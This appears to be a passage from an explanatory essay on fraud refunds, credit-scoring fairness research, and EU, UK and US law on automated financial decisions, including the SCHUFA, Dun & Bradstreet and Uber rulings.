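Missed fraud leaves victims without their money. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the maximum refund is £85,000, firms may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable, and the rules do not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency transactions.

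Official refund rates range from 61% to 97%, depending on what the source counts. PSR (2026) gives results for the first 18 months, to March 2026, and the PSR's statement on the Frontier Economics evaluation gives another rate. UK Finance's (2026) press release for its annual fraud report uses the widest definition.

| Refund rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Claims that the rules cover | PSR |
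| 88% (£316 million) | Money lost in claims that firms accepted as eligible, including sums above the cap | PSR |
| 65%, up from 54% before the rules | Money lost in scams reported to banks, including many that the rules do not cover | Frontier Economics |
| 61% (£354.3 million) | Money lost in all authorised fraud in 2025, including by businesses and on payments abroad | UK Finance |

The lower figures are a better guide for a victim who does not know which rules apply. People reported about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms treated about 301,500 as within the rules, so nearly a third fell outside them. Frontier Economics also cites a 2025 survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy and only half of scam victims sought a refund. If those who did not ask had lost as much as those who did, victims overall would have got back only about a third of their losses. The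 true share is probably higher, since people are more likely to let a small loss go.

Refunds also depend on the bank. Before the rules, the gap between the highest and lowest refund rates among the 14 largest banking groups was 61 percentage points, according to Payment Expert (2026). After they took effect, Frontier Economics found rates from 21% to 94%, though it warns that firms record claims differently and their customers fall for different scams. One firm rejected more than 25% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that ground. The share of claims in which firms judged the customer vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. The same customer could be judged vulnerable at one bank and careless at another, which matters because a vulnerable customer cannot be refused a refund for carelessness or charged the £100 deduction.

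The deduction takes a larger share from people with smaller losses. Someone tricked out of £150 may get back £50, a third of the loss, while someone who loses £20,000 may get back £19,900. Firms outside an earlier voluntary refund scheme made a deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% among firms that had joined it.

Victims of slow scams may also miss the 13-month deadline for reporting. People in romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, according to UK Finance's (2026) reply to the evaluation. The evaluation covered only the first year, so it could not measure how many people the deadline will exclude. The same delay explains a dispute about whether the rules reduced fraud. Frontier Economics dated scams by when the payment happened and estimated a fall of £73 million a year, while UK Finance dated them by when the bank closed the case and reported a 19% rise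 in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, on UK Finance's figures, losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million.

Customers who contest a refusal often win. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* reports that the ombudsman overturned the digital bank's decision in 34% of the 3,372 fraud cases brought against it in a single year. People who went to the ombudsman probably had stronger cases than average, so the rate does not apply to all of Monzo's refusals. But nobody reviews the cases of people who gave up, who are more likely to write poor English or be ashamed of what happened. The PSR plans to consult in December 2026 on treating claims more consistently, including guidance on how careful customers must be, with a decision due in May 2027.

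### The institutions' case

Banks have good reasons to act before they are certain of fraud. A transfer arrives almost immediately, and criminals move the money on through mule accounts, so a bank that investigates first may have nothing left to recover. A bank that releases a payment despite an alert also takes a legal risk, because logged alerts may become evidence of what it knew, as American lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau point out in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*. Banks aware of this risk will be more inclined to block payments.

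The need to act quickly justifies a short hold much better than a long freeze. Because of an error, Bank of America did not freeze the accounts that its filter flagged between 4 October and 2 December 2020 until mid-December. By then some had gone unfrozen for ten weeks, and any thief would have had plenty of time to empty them.

Criminals also exploit the procedures meant to protect customers. The CFPB accepted that many had filed false reports of theft on the unemployment cards, and in PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*, Bank of America said the states were partly responsible. In Britain, banks expected people to invent scams to collect refunds. Confirmed cases made up 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number in the Frontier Economics evaluation. The real share is probably higher, because firms said they suspected more cases than they could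 prove. Even if it were ten times the confirmed share by value, 95% of the money claimed would still come from other claims, so treating claimants as suspects would mostly hurt genuine victims.

A bank also cannot always explain its decisions. British law makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal that they have reported a suspected money launderer if doing so could damage an investigation, and a detailed explanation could teach a thief how to avoid the next alert. These limits apply to the reasons for suspicion. Bank of America's customers needed to know that their accounts were frozen, how to get them unfrozen and whom to ask, and the bank could have told them this while revealing little about its suspicions.

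A bank can also limit the harm to honest customers while it investigates. Suppose it freezes 100 accounts for a week, 20 of which belong to fraudsters, and lets every customer withdraw €50 a day. The fraudsters could withdraw at most €7,000. That would cost the bank about €88 for each of the 80 honest customers, who could all still buy food.

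## How the argument applies to credit scoring

A lender usually has more time to decide than a bank that suspects fraud, which may have to act within minutes. A loan applicant is also waiting for an answer, whereas a bank's customer may learn of a fraud decision only when a card stops working. A credit score is an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, so a high score is good for the applicant, unlike a high fraud score.

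### What a lender does with a score

The lender first accepts or refuses the application. Software may settle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to an underwriter, an employee who can ask for payslips or an explanation of an old debt. The lender also sets an interest rate and a credit limit, and a lower score usually means a higher rate and a smaller loan. If the borrower later misses a payment, the lender chooses between a reminder, a repayment plan and a debt collector.

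As with fraud alerts, two groups with identical scores can fare differently at any of these steps, but the harms and the available evidence differ in credit scoring.

| | Fraud alert on a payment | Credit application |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest customer wants | Approval of their own payments and refusal of a thief's | Usually a loan, on good terms |
| What the organisation can do | Approve, check or block | Refuse, or lend at a chosen price and limit |
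| When the outcome appears | When the customer disputes a payment | Over months or years, as the borrower repays or defaults |
| Harm from a wrong approval | A thief takes money from the bank or the customer | The lender loses money, and the borrower has a debt and a damaged record |
| Harm from a wrong refusal | A failed payment or a frozen account | No loan, or a worse one elsewhere |

Applicants for credit at least know that a lender has made a decision about them. American lenders must also give up to four reasons for a refusal, according to Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. But borrowers seldom know what rate the lender offered other people, so unequal rates are much harder to notice than a refusal.

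Lenders never see whether the people they refused would have repaid, which is the selective labels problem again. Repayment records collected by credit bureaus partly fill this gap, because someone who was refused a mortgage may still have a car loan or a credit card, and the records show how they handled it. No comparable record exists for a blocked card payment.

Defaults are also far more common than fraud. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, reports a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months in a sample of 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. In the American data that Meursault and colleagues used, the most profitable threshold refused 10% of the people who would repay and 71% of those who would default. If the same rates held at Alcarva's lender, it would refuse 85 people who would repay and 108 who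 would default out of every 1,000 applicants. More than half of its refusals would be correct, compared with about 8% of fraud alerts at the French card fraud rate.

The fairness metric equality of opportunity also has a different meaning in lending. It requires the lender to approve the same share of reliable applicants from each group, so the mistake it measures is refusing someone who would have repaid. That mistake corresponds to a false alert in fraud detection, not a missed fraud.

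### When a loan does harm

Unlike approving a genuine payment, approving an honest loan application can harm the customer, because a borrower who cannot keep up the repayments ends up with a debt and a worse credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) examines what this means for fairness metrics by analysing how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score.

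In their model, each score x corresponds to a probability p(x) of repaying. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan changes the score on average by

Δ(x) = 75 × p(x) − 150 × (1 − p(x)) = 225 × p(x) − 150

This is positive only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. People whom the lender refuses keep their old scores, so for the whole group

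average change = sum over all scores x of (share of the group with score x) × (share of them who get a loan) × Δ(x)

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, then under the cost rule the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Applicants break even at 67%, so those between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but the bank refuses them. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more to a group helps the applicants in this range, but on average it harms those below 67%.

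Suppose a bank earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default. Group A has 10,000 applicants, of whom 8,000 have a 90% chance of repaying and 2,000 have a 70% chance. Group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 10% chance.

| Rule | Loans to group B | Bank's profit from group B | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
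| Highest profit | 300 | €15,000 | +15.8 |
| Equality of opportunity | 464 | €6,800 | +17.0 |
| Equal approval rates | 800 | −€100,000 | −21.0 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 80% of group A, including 84% of its members who would repay. Equality of opportunity requires the bank to lend to 84% of the people in group B who would repay too, which takes another 164 loans to people with a 70% chance of repaying. Their scores rise slightly on average. Under equal approval rates, the bank lends to 80% of group B as well, because it would lose even more by lending less to group A. Of the 800 loans to group B, 300 then go to people with a 10% chance of repaying, whose scores fall by an average of 127.5 points. At about 635 loans, group B's average score would stay the same.

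Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the sizes of the groups and how their scores are spread. Equality of opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. In their model, lending for profit alone never lowers the average, provided that the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repaid loan, is greater than the borrower's.

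"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also applied its model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates across groups lowered the average score of Black consumers. Equality of opportunity and profit-seeking had similar effects to each other, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered the average, because the bank lent so cautiously to everyone. These results combine real scores with assumptions about how the bank lends and how repayment or default changes a borrower's score.

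The model also treats a refusal as harmless and the score as a measure of wellbeing. If an applicant needed the loan to buy a car and keep a job, the score does not reflect the harm of being refused, and a borrower who skips meals to repay still gains 75 points. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. They also suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds a similar idea into training by requiring a model to meet limits on its measured later effects. This requires records of what happened to people after the lender's decisions, and fraud teams would need the same records for customers they wrongly blocked.

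### When the same people apply again

The lender's interests can also change after one round, because applicants return with new scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy would then be better for the lender too. A loan just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing on average. If the borrower repays, the lender gains a better customer, and if the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. Lending slightly below break-even therefore leaves the lender better off in the next round whenever repayment raises scores.

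The simulation used 500,000 applicants from the same American credit data, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earned. A default took 150 points off an applicant's score and, unlike in Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal took off 50. The fairness rule reduced refusals in the group that had more of them, Black applicants. The most profitable threshold for Black applicants in the first round was a score of about 655.

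| Points gained by repaying | Threshold for Black applicants above which a fairer policy was better |
|---|---|
| 37.5 | 620 |
| 75 | 580 |
| 150 | 550 |

Here "better" means that either the lender or the worse-off group gained and neither lost. The result depended on the fairness rule. When the researchers instead tried to equalise refusal rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

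The comparison counts the lender's results only after scores have changed, so it leaves out the extra defaults on the first round of loans. A lender that cut its threshold from 655 to 550 might need several rounds to recover those losses, or might never recover them.

Another of their simulations shows that a lender's accuracy can improve while its loans harm borrowers. In this simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lending to more Black applicants left more of them with defaults and lower scores, and the lender's accuracy improved because it was now right to refuse them.

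### The price of the loan

A borrower who gets a loan can still pay more than an equally risky borrower. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked for this in American mortgages in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Their method relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, set their own price for credit risk and take that risk over from the lender. If two borrowers in the same risk category pay different interest rates, the lender's risk of losses from default cannot explain the difference.

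Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than others of equal risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In an earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated the cost at $765 million and the difference in rates at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.036 on refinancing. On a $200,000 mortgage, 0.079 points is about $158 a year. Few borrowers would notice that, and an auditor who tested only the credit score or the approval rates would miss it.

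Financial technology lenders, which rely more on software than on loan officers, had similar gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but smaller gaps on some government-insured mortgages. Automation may therefore have reduced the disparity, but it did not eliminate it.

Better predictions can widen price gaps too. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models of default on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from the machine-learning models. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they add that the unequal effects appeared in interest rates, while machine learning helped disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend.

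A more accurate credit model can give a group more access to loans and also create a gap in interest rates. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and its old model puts everyone in group B at 12%. A better model finds that half of them are at 8% and half at 16%. Half of group B can now borrow, but at higher interest rates than group A's borrowers, whom the model puts at 3%. The result of an audit would depend on whether it measured approvals, which have risen for group B, or interest rates, which now differ between the groups.

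### Thin files

The score may also be less informative about some applicants than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit bureau records for 50 million Americans to data on their homes and mortgages. To estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have defaulted, they checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind within two years on a credit card, car loan or home equity line. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted default 7% less well for minority applicants and 9% less well for low-income applicants, measured by the area under the ROC curve.

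They then looked for the cause by training their own models on 364,979 applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight barely narrowed the gap. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as a past default or a "thin" file with few loans or a short history. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, perhaps because some lenders do not report missed payments to the bureau or because these borrowers' lives are harder to predict.

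Blattner and Nelson also built an economic model of mortgage lending and used it to estimate that minority applicants' scores were 2.2 times as noisy as other people's. In a simulation that held each group's real risk of default fixed, making the scores equally precise shrank the gap in approval rates by about half. The noise estimate is more reliable than the simulation result, because the lending model and the test based on other loans gave similar gaps in precision.

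A refusal also leaves the applicant with little credit history, so their next score is imprecise too. Liu and colleagues leave this out, since a loan in their model changes only the borrower's score. In practice, a first loan also gives lenders information about the borrower, so a small one may be worth making even at a slight expected loss. Fraud scores are similarly imprecise for someone who has just opened an account, but an active customer builds up a payment history in weeks.

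### A lower threshold for poorer neighbourhoods

Meursault and colleagues tested lowering the threshold for the group whose scores are noisier, a remedy that needs no new data. Using credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021, they predicted whether people would fall 90 days behind on any account within two years. They compared poorer neighbourhoods, where the typical income is below 80% of that in the surrounding area, with all others. Under a single threshold, a hypothetical lender approved 85% of reliable applicants in poorer neighbourhoods and 91% in the others. The researchers then lowered the threshold only for poorer neighbourhoods until the shares matched, so nobody elsewhere lost a loan.

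This cost the lender about 0.6% of its simulated profit, assuming that a default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns. A lender that switched from an older type of model to machine learning at the same time would still have increased its profit. In poorer areas, the share of residents who were approved and would repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

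Out of every 1,000 residents, the lender would therefore approve 96 more people who repay and 18 more who default. By the paper's own measure, these loans would add 96 − 4 × 18 = 24 units of profit, which does not fit the reported cost, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong. If the shares are right, Liu and colleagues' point values imply that the 114 new borrowers would gain an average of 39 points each, though the 18 who defaulted would each lose 150.

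The lender in this study also charges everyone the same price, and Meursault and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant approved on much worse terms may be no better off. They leave open whether American law would allow the separate thresholds.

### Newer models and missed payments

Alcarva compared several models and corrections on the Southern European lender's data, excluding sensitive characteristics from all the models. Under a simple logistic regression, the approval rate of a group disadvantaged by ethnicity and economic position was 0.67 times that of other applicants. A neural network predicted default better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.792 instead of 0.734, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the area under the curve by about 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that is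 trained to predict the applicant's group, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an area of 0.765, still better than the logistic regression.

This is useful evidence that a lender does not have to choose between an accurate model and a less unequal one. But the results, including the approval ratio of 0.85, describe only the model. They do not show what the newly approved applicants would pay, how underwriters would treat them, or how many would be harmed by a loan they could not repay.

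The default rates that a credit-scoring model learns from depend partly on the lender's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups take out loans, and 100 in each group miss a payment. The lender offers a repayment plan to 60 of the 100 in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. Half of those with a plan catch up, and the others who missed a payment fall 90 days behind and are recorded as defaults. The lender therefore records 70 defaults in group A and 85 in group B, and its next model will rate group B as riskier. If the lender then charges group B more, some borrowers who would have managed the old payments will miss the new ones.

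## When the law treats a score as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company. When a lender rejects an applicant because of a bought score, the scoring company can say that it refused nobody, and the lender can say that it doesn't know how the score was produced. A bank that buys fraud scores from a software firm could leave a customer in the same position. Which firm owes the customer an explanation depends on which one legally made the decision.

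In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data. It applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

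The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It also accepted that the score affected applicants significantly, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

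The Court was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not demand the reasoning from SCHUFA, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender generally does not have the reasoning.

When a score counts as a decision, Article 22 forbids the company from producing it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court that referred the case thought that only one section of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and doubted that it did, because that section regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but said that any authorising law must contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, steps to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and the person's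 right to human intervention, to give their side and to challenge the result.

*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, stresses that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the division of labour that Scantamburlo and colleagues proposed, in which the decision-maker bears the final responsibility. Under the ruling, a modeler takes on duties to the public depending on how closely its client follows the score, which the modeler may not know.

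### How much is "strongly"?

The judgment gives no percentage. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do with a low score, so it did not have to say where strong reliance begins.

Suppose two banks each refuse 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The first would have refused 900 of those 950 anyway, based on its own records of their income and debts, so the score changed the result for 50 applicants. The second would have refused only 300 without the score, so the score changed the result for 650. The Court relied on the fact that low scorers are refused in almost all cases, which is true of both banks. But the Court also spoke of a score that plays "a determining role", which describes only the second bank.

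The invented bank does not follow the fraud score blindly, because its app clears most of the genuine payments that the model wrongly flags. But if the rest belong to customers who cannot use the app, a flag on their payments nearly always leads to a block. The same score could then be a decision for these customers and a preliminary step for others. A single blocked purchase may also be too minor to count as a significant effect, though freezing an account that holds someone's wages would surely count.

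Banks have a better chance than credit agencies of finding a law that authorises their automated decisions. The preamble to the GDPR names monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may allow such decisions. But the preamble does not authorise them itself, and any law that does must include safeguards.

### A right to an explanation

In the next case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The firm later gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

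In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held that a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. It suggested that telling CK how much different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

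The expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the firm had processed. If a man with the same record would have got the contract, CK could have learned this from an explanation of this kind, whereas neither her score nor the formula would have made it plain to her.

The right to an explanation has an important limit, since the ruling concerns decisions within Article 22. On a narrow reading, a firm can avoid the duty to explain by adding a human reviewer, provided that the review is real. Two years before the ruling, Metikoš (2023) criticised this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), arguing that people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The paper notes that Austria's data protection authority granted one in such a case in 2020.

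### Drivers accused of fraud

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how substantial a human review must be. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. The team's protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output.

A lower court had accepted this arrangement. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, the judge thought that a final decision by two employees counted as human intervention. On appeal, Uber lost for three of the four drivers. The company could not explain how the staff had influenced the outcome, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a Serbian law firm's account, adds that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or heard their side. *Historic digital rights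 win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, quotes the court as finding that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court was not persuaded that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had interviewed the remaining driver in person before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence of human intervention than a signature, because it can bring in facts that the software does not have. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the result, since reviewers can still defer to a score after a conversation.

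The court ruled on how Uber had reached its decisions and what it had to disclose, not on whether the drivers had cheated. The ruling against Ola, another taxi platform, was about access to data rather than dismissals. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that drivers wanted to see the data Ola held on them, including a "fraud probability score", and the court ordered Ola to provide it. For both companies, the standard was that a driver must be able to understand the reasons for a decision. Metikoš reports that this meant disclosing the factors considered and, in aggregate, how much weight each one had.

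Uber was slow to comply. The EU agency Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

The Dutch data protection authority then took up a wider complaint, passed on by the French regulator CNIL, and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, as well as suspensions and permanent removals for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports for Reuters that the company says the suspensions are usually brief and that a person always reviewed a permanent closure for fraud.

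Banks have reason to watch that appeal. If the regulator is right, an automatic freeze counts as a decision from the day it starts, even if an analyst reviews it a week later. Banks might still be able to freeze accounts, because a law may authorise it, but they would owe the customer the safeguards from the start. Uber's drivers, like many of Bank of America's cardholders, lost access to their income before anybody heard their side.

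### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their purpose. Apart from the uses it bans, its strictest requirements apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Whether a fraud score counts as high-risk therefore depends on where an organisation uses it.

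| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a loan applicant | High-risk |
| Model that detects fraud in loan applications | Exempt |
| Fraud score for card payments | Not on the list |
| Fraud score used to cut, stop or reclaim public benefits | Probably high-risk, because the entry on benefits has no fraud exemption |
| Fraud score for home insurance claims | Not on the list, which covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

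Providers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even when an employee made the final decision. Metikoš had complained that the draft Act contained no such right. The final version grants it for credit scores but not for the fraud scores that fall outside the high-risk list.

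According to the Act's preamble, credit scoring is on the list because a credit score determines access to money and to essentials such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The preamble also states that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but it gives no reason. A likely reason is that EU rules already require banks to monitor payments for fraud, and that legislators did not want to slow down a service that protects customers.

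The exemption's weakness is that a frozen account cuts people off from the same essentials. Someone whose wages are stuck there can't pay the rent or the electricity bill, and may be worse off than an applicant who was refused a loan. The exemption also depends on what a lender says its system is for. Some lenders treat a borrower who never makes a first payment as a suspected fraudster. A model trained on that label both detects fraud and predicts default, but a lender that called it a fraud model would have lighter duties.

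Others think the list is too short in general. The blog that carried *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) also published a recommendation to extend the Act to all financial services and to make providers of AI-powered services liable for the damage their systems cause. That would cover payment fraud, but it would also require the same paperwork for a system that asks a customer for one tap on a phone as for one that closes accounts. A rule based on the severity of the action would fit fraud better.

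The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on that date in May 2026. Credit applicants would then get these protections 16 months later than planned.

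### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. Firms may now automate significant decisions on any ordinary legal basis, whereas the EU allows this in only three situations. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Firms must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. In 2023, Worker Info Exchange warned that an earlier bill would strip workers of protection against automated dismissal. That bill lapsed, and the 2025 Act keeps the right to a review but makes automation much easier to justify.

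The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires firms to consider how far profiling produced the result. This resembles the Amsterdam court's test. But the SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, so it is unclear whether a British company that only sells scores has made a decision.

The new rules may not cover DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. Staff who cannot see its rating make every refusal, which is meaningful involvement by almost any standard, and the short wait for referred requests may not be significant enough to trigger the safeguards. The referral gap between nationalities is therefore a matter for the Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits practices that put people who share a characteristic such as race at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the practice is a proportionate way of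 achieving a legitimate aim.

### Unequal effects in American lending

American law has moved away from that kind of test for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex and age. The CFPB, the agency that fined Bank of America, applies the act through rules known as Regulation B. For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a practice that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others could be unlawful unless the lender could justify it, even if there was no intent to discriminate.

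The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency argued that the words "on the basis of" in the Act do not refer to the effects of an action. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

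Alcarva found that a corrected neural network was both more accurate and less unequal than a simple logistic regression. Under the effects test, an applicant refused by the simple model could have argued that a fairer and more accurate alternative existed. Applicants lose that argument under the new rule, which requires them to show that the lender meant to discriminate. That will be hard to show if the lender never looked at the gap between groups.

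The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, arguing that ECOA itself allows claims about unequal effects. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects an appeal whichever side wins. Even if the plaintiffs win, ECOA protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, so people refused credit in the meantime may get nothing.

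The Fair Housing Act still allows claims about unequal effects, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes. A homebuyer can therefore challenge a mortgage model on those grounds, while a car loan applicant cannot bring such a claim against a car loan model. The Act can also cover home insurance, which is how the Huskey case against State Farm reached court.

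These credit rules offer little protection in payment fraud cases. Lenders must give reasons for refusing an application, but Regulation B does not generally count a declined card payment at a shop as such a refusal. The law that the CFPB enforced against Bank of America covered how the bank investigated thefts after customers reported them, and did not regulate the quality of the filter itself.

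### Model, decision or remedy

The rules differ in which part of the decision system they examine.

| Rule | The model | The decision | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sound methods and few errors, as a safeguard | Whether a person really took part | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | Which data counted, and how | Why this person got this result | Only indirectly, by making a challenge possible |
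| AI Act, high-risk uses | Data, accuracy and documentation | Human oversight and an explanation | Very little |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Little | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Human intervention, a response and a challenge |
| UK Equality Act | Its effects on groups | Its effects on groups | A claim in court |
| ECOA since July 2026 | Intentional discrimination | Intentional discrimination, and reasons for a refusal | A claim in court |

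The GDPR comes closest to the view that fairness belongs to the decision system, because whether it treats a score as a decision depends on what the lender does with the score. But it protects people individually. A customer in the invented bank's group B could use it to contest a blocked payment and still not learn that the bank blocks group B's payments four times as often. The Equality Act and the Fair Housing Act do allow claims based on comparisons between groups, but claimants largely have to find the figures themselves, which the plaintiffs in the Huskey case have struggled to do.

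### What firms may keep secret

Uber told the Amsterdam court that explaining its anti-fraud process would help people get round it and give competitors an advantage. The court held that refusing to explain anything was disproportionate, because Uber could have disclosed part of the process. A Dutch court later accepted, for the time being, the explanation Uber gave one driver. An automated rule had used the number of rides the driver performed, the number of cancelled rides that earned a fee, and the ratio between the two, which suggested that the driver was collecting fees dishonestly. A driver can respond to that explanation, perhaps by showing that passengers kept cancelling at a busy airport.

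In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting it may see. A national law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority, as an Austrian law did.

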